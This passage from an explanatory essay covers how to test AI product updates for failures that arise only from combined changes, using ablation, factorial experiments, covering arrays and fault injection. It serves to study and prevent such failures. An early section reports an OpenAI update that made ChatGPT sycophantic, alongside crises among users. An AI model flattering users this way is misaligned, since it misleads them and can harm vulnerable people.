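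In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower, so after eight updates both were down 5 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let the software get worse.

A fixed baseline lets software lose most of its later gains as long as it still beats the original. For this reason, the policy that compared every version with the first one approved did worst in another simulation, where the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each version to be acceptable against all earlier approved versions. This rule was stricter, and comparing each version only with the last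 one gave better average performance in that simulation. They also assumed that the patients stay the same over time, which is less realistic for a chatbot whose users keep finding new uses for it.

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 restored a version from late March that had already become more sycophantic. The company described this version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that required future models to be no more sycophantic than this version would have allowed part of the problem to remain.

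The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They did not attribute these cases to a single version.

The word "goblin" spread in a similar way. Its use rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, an increase that did not seem alarming, and rose again with GPT-5.4. Training for the Nerdy personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. Some of the model's own answers then became training data, and the habit spread to conversations without that personality. OpenAI writes that no falling evaluation score pointed to the cause.

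### Do the companies' fixes work?

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an opt-in trial before some releases. These changes address what went wrong in April, because testers' unease could now stop a launch and a test would measure the flattery they had noticed.

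The opt-in trial could help because volunteers can describe problems that nobody thought to measure. But people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may like it more than others do, and they may not include the vulnerable users who face the greatest risk. OpenAI could reduce this bias by recruiting some testers and asking them to compare versions over several weeks.

Some evidence suggests that the model improved. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite outside experts who found it safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But GPT-5 was a new model with different training, so its results don't show how much the new gates contributed.

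The goblins are a mixed result for the new process. They spread over several releases despite the promised improvements, but they are not a safety problem, and a company might reasonably let them through. Hands-on testing worked in this case, since employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately and added an instruction to suppress it.

Anthropic responded to the Claude Code episode by promising wider staff use of the public build and a broad set of evaluations for every change to the model's instructions. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release. More use of the public build is sensible, but it might not have revealed the caching bug, because the display change hid the bug even in that build.

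A gradual rollout limits the damage from a problem that tests missed. Suppose an update causes serious harm in one conversation out of 10,000, and people have a million conversations a day. If the company gives the update to 1% of users for three days, it should expect 3 cases, with a 95% chance of at least one. If it gives the update to all users for three days instead, it should expect 300.

Those 3 cases help only if someone recognises them. OpenAI had already tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, and the results encouraged it to continue. A slower rollout judged by the same measures could have led to the same decision a few weeks later. Gradual rollouts also increase the number of versions in use at once, which partly explains why the Claude Code complaints were so confusing. A company can reduce that confusion by recording which changes each user has and keeping some users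 on the old version for comparison.

After its infrastructure bugs in 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers. In spring 2026, users again noticed problems that the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce. These problems are not a fair test of the earlier fixes, because they were in Claude Code itself and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the underlying service was unaffected. The new tests may have helped with that, though the company doesn't say so.

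Component tests are still necessary even with better whole-system tests. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticises Anthropic's apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and its decision to rely more on evaluations. A test could detect the compiler bug directly by checking whether the most probable word had disappeared from the list of candidates, while an evaluation of Claude's answers would only show occasional bad results from which engineers would have to infer the bug.

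Automated review could find some flaws before any evaluation runs. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the code changes that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review matters more as people read less of the code themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

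The back-test is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, in code that Anthropic already knew was faulty. The company did not report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code. Anthropic could evaluate the tool and the company's other gates by inserting a range of known flaws into test versions of the product. It could then record how many flaws each gate catches and how often each gate rejects a version with no inserted flaw.

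## How many combinations need to be tested?

Ten changes that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a system. If each version takes an hour to test, testing them all takes about six weeks. If each also needs a day of training first, it takes nearly three years. A team has to test far fewer versions, and every way of choosing them leaves some failures undetected.

### One change at a time

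In an ablation, a team removes or reverts one element at a time and measures the effect. For ten changes, the team tests 11 versions, the full system and ten that each lack one change. Anthropic used ablation on the lines of Claude Code's instructions. A team can also start from the old system and add each change alone.

Testing changes one at a time gives different results depending on whether the team adds or removes them. In the earlier example, harm occurs in 0.2% of uses with neither change, 0.4% with A, 0.5% with B and 3% with both. A team that adds each change separately to the original system never observes the 3% rate. A team that starts with both changes and removes each separately finds that removing either one prevents most of the harm. Removing A lowers the rate by 2.5 points, to 0.5%, and removing B lowers it by 2.6 points, to 0.4%. These reductions add up to 5.1 points, although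 the two changes together raised the rate by only 2.8, because the sum counts the interaction between A and B twice.

Removing one part at a time doesn't show what each part contributes when two parts do the same job. If two filters catch the same harmful requests, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear useless. A team that removed both because of these results would let those requests through.

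An ablation should rerun the whole task after each removal, even when the removed part has its own score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and found that improvements in one layer of a system often don't show up in completed tasks.

### Factorial experiments

A full factorial experiment tests all 1,024 versions. It can measure the effect of each change, the 45 interactions between pairs, the 120 among sets of three, and so on up to the interaction among all ten. To measure the effect of A, the team compares the 512 versions that have A with the 512 that don't, so every test counts towards every estimate. In an ablation, only two of the 11 versions count towards each estimate. If the team divides its tests equally among those 11 versions, it needs 5.5 times as many tests in total for the same precision.

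A fractional factorial experiment tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. The smallest useful one covers three changes with four versions instead of eight.

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Each change is on in two versions and off in two. But C is on exactly when only one of A and B is on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of C from the interaction between A and B. Suppose C does nothing and the harm rates for A and B are those above. The two versions with C then have rates of 0.5% and 0.4%, which average 0.45%, and the two without it have rates of 0.2% and 3%, which average 1.6%. C therefore appears to prevent more than two-thirds of the harm.

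Larger fractions reduce this confusion. For ten changes, a standard design with 32 versions separates the effect of each change from all the pairwise interactions, but mixes some of those interactions with one another. The standard design that also separates the pairwise interactions from one another needs 128 versions. Both designs assume that interactions among three or more changes are small.

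### Covering arrays

A covering array ensures that every combination of a chosen size occurs in at least one test, but it isn't designed to measure effects. The four versions in the table are also a covering array for pairs. The same array is an example in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Every pair of changes takes all four combinations of values, once each. From top to bottom, columns A and B give off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. Columns A and C give off-off, off-on, on-on and on-off. Columns B and C give off-off, on-on, off-on and on-off.

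Six tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of each pair among ten changes. In the first test, all ten are off. Each change is then on in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, so every two changes are on together at least once. Because the sets are different but equally large, each change in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off.

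According to the NIST guide, 13 tests cover every combination of three factors. The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added. A system with 34 on-or-off settings has about 17 billion configurations, but 33 tests cover every combination of three settings.

A covering array can reveal that a harmful pair exists without identifying it. Suppose exactly one pair of changes causes a failure, and only when both are on. In the six-test array, one or two tests will fail, and three of the 45 pairs will always fit the results. The team can then find the right pair by testing two of the three separately. But a failure can also depend on a change being off. If only version 4 fails in the smaller array, the cause could be A with B, but it could also be A without C or B without C, because C might be a safeguard. Kuhn and colleagues warn that finding the exact cause may take substantial further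 testing.

Putting many changes in one test also makes masking more likely. Each of the last five tests in the six-test array has six changes turned on. If one of them crashes the system, testers learn little about the other five. *Combinatorial Robustness Testing with Negative Test Cases* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) points out that error handling can hide other inputs in the same way, and extends the method to deal with it.

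### How many factors do real failures involve?

Testing pairs is enough only if harmful combinations are rarely larger than pairs. To test this, researchers at NIST examined reports of software failures and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, that failure has a count of two.

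*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier studies. The 2010 guide added two more data sets. For each number of conditions, the table gives the percentage of failures that required that many or fewer.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
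|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | Not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions. If that held for all failures in a system, a test set with every combination of six values would find every failure that exhaustive testing could. Testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures in these data sets.

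The structure of ordinary software may explain this. What a program does next depends on the conditions it checks, and most conditions are simple. Of 7,685 conditions in a sample of aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two.

The data are limited because only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and researchers deliberately planted the faults in the collision avoidance software. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. A failure that needs seven conditions would also be rare and hard to reproduce, so it might never lead to a usable report. But some of the counts may be too high, because researchers assumed the worst case when browser and server reports were unclear. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* still recommends covering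 combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but doesn't guarantee that this will find every defect.

A bigger problem for compound failures is that NIST counted the conditions that trigger a failure, not the flaws that have to combine to cause one. The fault itself may be a single bug, as in the microwave oven. In the Tempe crash, correcting any one of several flaws would probably have helped, so tests that introduced those flaws only two at a time might have shown little harm. Tests of pairs would also have missed the sets of three agent updates that Zhang and colleagues found to be unsafe only together.

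### Does this apply to trained models?

The explanation based on simple conditions doesn't apply to a neural network, which makes its decisions through arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers. Also, a conventional bug usually either occurs or doesn't, but a change to a model may raise the rate of harm from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the model may answer the same question differently on another try. Testing each combination only once therefore proves very little.

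Much of the software for testing models is poorly equipped for this. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 tools that run evaluations. Only 22.8% of them estimate the uncertainty in their scores, and only 8.8% alert the user when a score falls from one run to the next.

The factors to combine are also less obvious. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes methods that cover combinations of active neurons, of objects in an image, or of regions in a model's internal representation of its inputs. Covering neurons can take a lot of computation in a large model. A team that has just made ten changes can at least use those changes as its factors.

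Some results suggest that small combinations predict larger ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) distorted the inputs to four image models and one language model. The language model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, despite typos, synonyms and changes in punctuation. Each of three distortions was either absent or at one of five levels of severity, giving 216 combinations. The researchers tested the 91 combinations with at most two distortions and trained a second model to predict the other 125. The aggregate error was below 7%, including in a version with four distortions, and the method saved 60% to 80% of the model runs. The error was as high as 10.9 percentage points when all three distortions were severe, where a safety team might most want an accurate answer.

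*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) found that pairs worked much less well. It tested four models on 1,500 questions about images, with five kinds of damage to the image and five to the text, each at four strengths. In one case, a model still gave the correct answer, "black", when the photograph was slightly blurred or the question had a few misread characters, but it answered "brown" when both flaws were present.

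That design has 20 image tests, 20 text tests and 400 combinations per question. For the two Qwen models, 26% and 29% of the questions that passed every image test and every text test failed at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. About 90% of the failed tests failed again when repeated, so most of the failures were probably not due to chance.

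Covering arrays with 25 combinations found only 53% and 57% of the affected questions. The arrays included every pair of settings for four factors, the kind and strength of each type of damage, but many failures required a particular combination of all four. Testing the most severe damage first found 65% and 68%. Ranking the combinations by how often they had caused other models to fail found about 80% in 25 tests. A team that already has results from earlier models can do this with little extra work, but collecting them from scratch would have taken more than 300,000 model runs.

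Arif and colleagues predict average accuracy, while Wan and Wang test whether a particular question ever fails. Results from small combinations may therefore be a reasonable guide for a gate that limits the average rate of harm, but a weak one for rare, severe failures. Wan and Wang tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their percentages may not hold for larger ones.

Covering arrays can also test the effect of order. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues rearranged the answers to multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six orders are enough to put any three answers in every possible sequence. For several questions, at least half of the six new orders changed the model's answer. The same method could be used to test changes to a pipeline, since editing and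 compression gave different results in different orders. A team can try every pair of changes in both orders with only two runs, one in any order and one in the reverse order.

Some combinations can also appear more often than others in training data. In a pilot study with older machine learning methods, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that this unevenness could help or hurt performance, and that adding more data did not always fix it. Counting combinations in the data therefore does not replace testing the model.

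### Why interactions need more data

Once a team suspects a particular pair, it can measure the interaction by testing four versions, with neither change, A alone, B alone and both. Suppose it runs N tests, a quarter on each version, and individual results have variance σ² in every version. The average for each version then has variance

σ² / (N/4) = 4σ²/N

Let m₀, m_A, m_B and m_AB be the four averages. The main effect of A is its average effect with and without B:

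main effect = (m_AB + m_A)/2 − (m_B + m₀)/2

Each average has a weight of one half, and variances scale with the square of the weight, so the main effect has variance 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N. The interaction is

interaction = m_AB − m_A − m_B + m₀

Each average now has a weight of one, so the variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N. This is four times the variance of the main effect estimate, so the team needs four times as many tests to measure the interaction as precisely. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the team needs 16 times as many tests to measure it with the same precision relative to its size.

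For an agent that completes about 70% of its tasks, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a main effect of 3 percentage points takes about 7,300 tests in total. Detecting an interaction of 3 points takes about 29,000 tests, and detecting one of 1.5 points takes about 117,000.

Dangerous interactions may be easier to find because they can be much larger than the separate effects. In the example where harm rises to 3%, the interaction is 2.3 percentage points and the rates are low, so about 600 tests of each version would be enough. Testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms, which a second test on new data can rule out.

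If every version needs its own training run, adding test questions won't remove the random variation between runs. Suppose that the scores of models trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one training run per version, the interaction has a standard error of at least 2 points. Detecting an interaction of 3 points would take roughly four runs of each of the four versions, or 16 in total. Repeating runs is easier for changes to prompts, tools or memory, which don't require retraining.

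### Fault injection

A team can also introduce flaws deliberately, which is called fault injection. The team adds a realistic flaw to a test copy of the system and records whether the checks detect it, how far the damage spreads and how long recovery takes. It then compares the results with those from a copy without the flaw. Testing ten flaws separately takes ten tests, and testing every pair takes another 45.

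The main weakness is that the team can only test for flaws it has thought of. Past incidents can help. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 160 papers and software repositories, and they recommend using records of real failures to choose which faults to inject. They also found gaps between the faults that existing tools can simulate and the failures that occur in practice.

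Paul and Nandy followed this approach, collecting 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymous company reports. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or triggered an alert to engineers. They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example of a failure mode |
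|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers when the retrieved text is poor |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up the rest of the system |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | Data that changes type between components |

In about half of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong results. These silent incidents took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

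Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components and injected one fault for each failure mode. They ran 100 trials for each fault and safeguard. The safeguards included circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component, and quality checks between components. With three or more safeguards, the average recovery time fell 71%, from 28.7 minutes to 8.4.

That figure probably overstates the benefit for most companies. The comparison system had only basic monitoring, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that real teams often also have automatic retries. They tested a single design, and their incidents come from a few companies and a few popular software frameworks. A team can use the 23 failure modes as a list of flaws to inject, but should measure the effect of its own safeguards.

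The experiment also provides little evidence about how faults combine, because each scenario contained only one. The 23 faults form 253 pairs, so testing every pair would have taken 11 times as many scenarios. Injecting a single fault can still reveal a compound failure if the other flaw is already in the system. In one of the incidents, a tiny rounding error changed a threshold as data passed between two programming languages, and a check for exact equality then dropped 23% of the results. Injecting the rounding error alone would reveal the problem in any system that already had the equality check.

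### Choosing a design

A test design covers only the factors that the team has listed. For example, an array of ten product changes would not have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations. STPA can help a team decide which factors to include before it counts combinations. The best design depends on how the team expects the flaws to combine.

| How flaws combine | Suitable design | Result to look for |
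|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | A fractional factorial experiment, plus a test of all changes together against a fixed baseline | Small losses that together exceed the limit |
| Interaction | A covering array to find suspects, then a two-by-two factorial experiment on each suspected pair | More harm together than the separate effects predict |
| Common cause | Fault injection into a shared service or assumption | Several safeguards that fail at once |
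| Masking | Injection of a known flaw, with and without the part that may be hiding it | A check that detects the flaw only when that part is gone |
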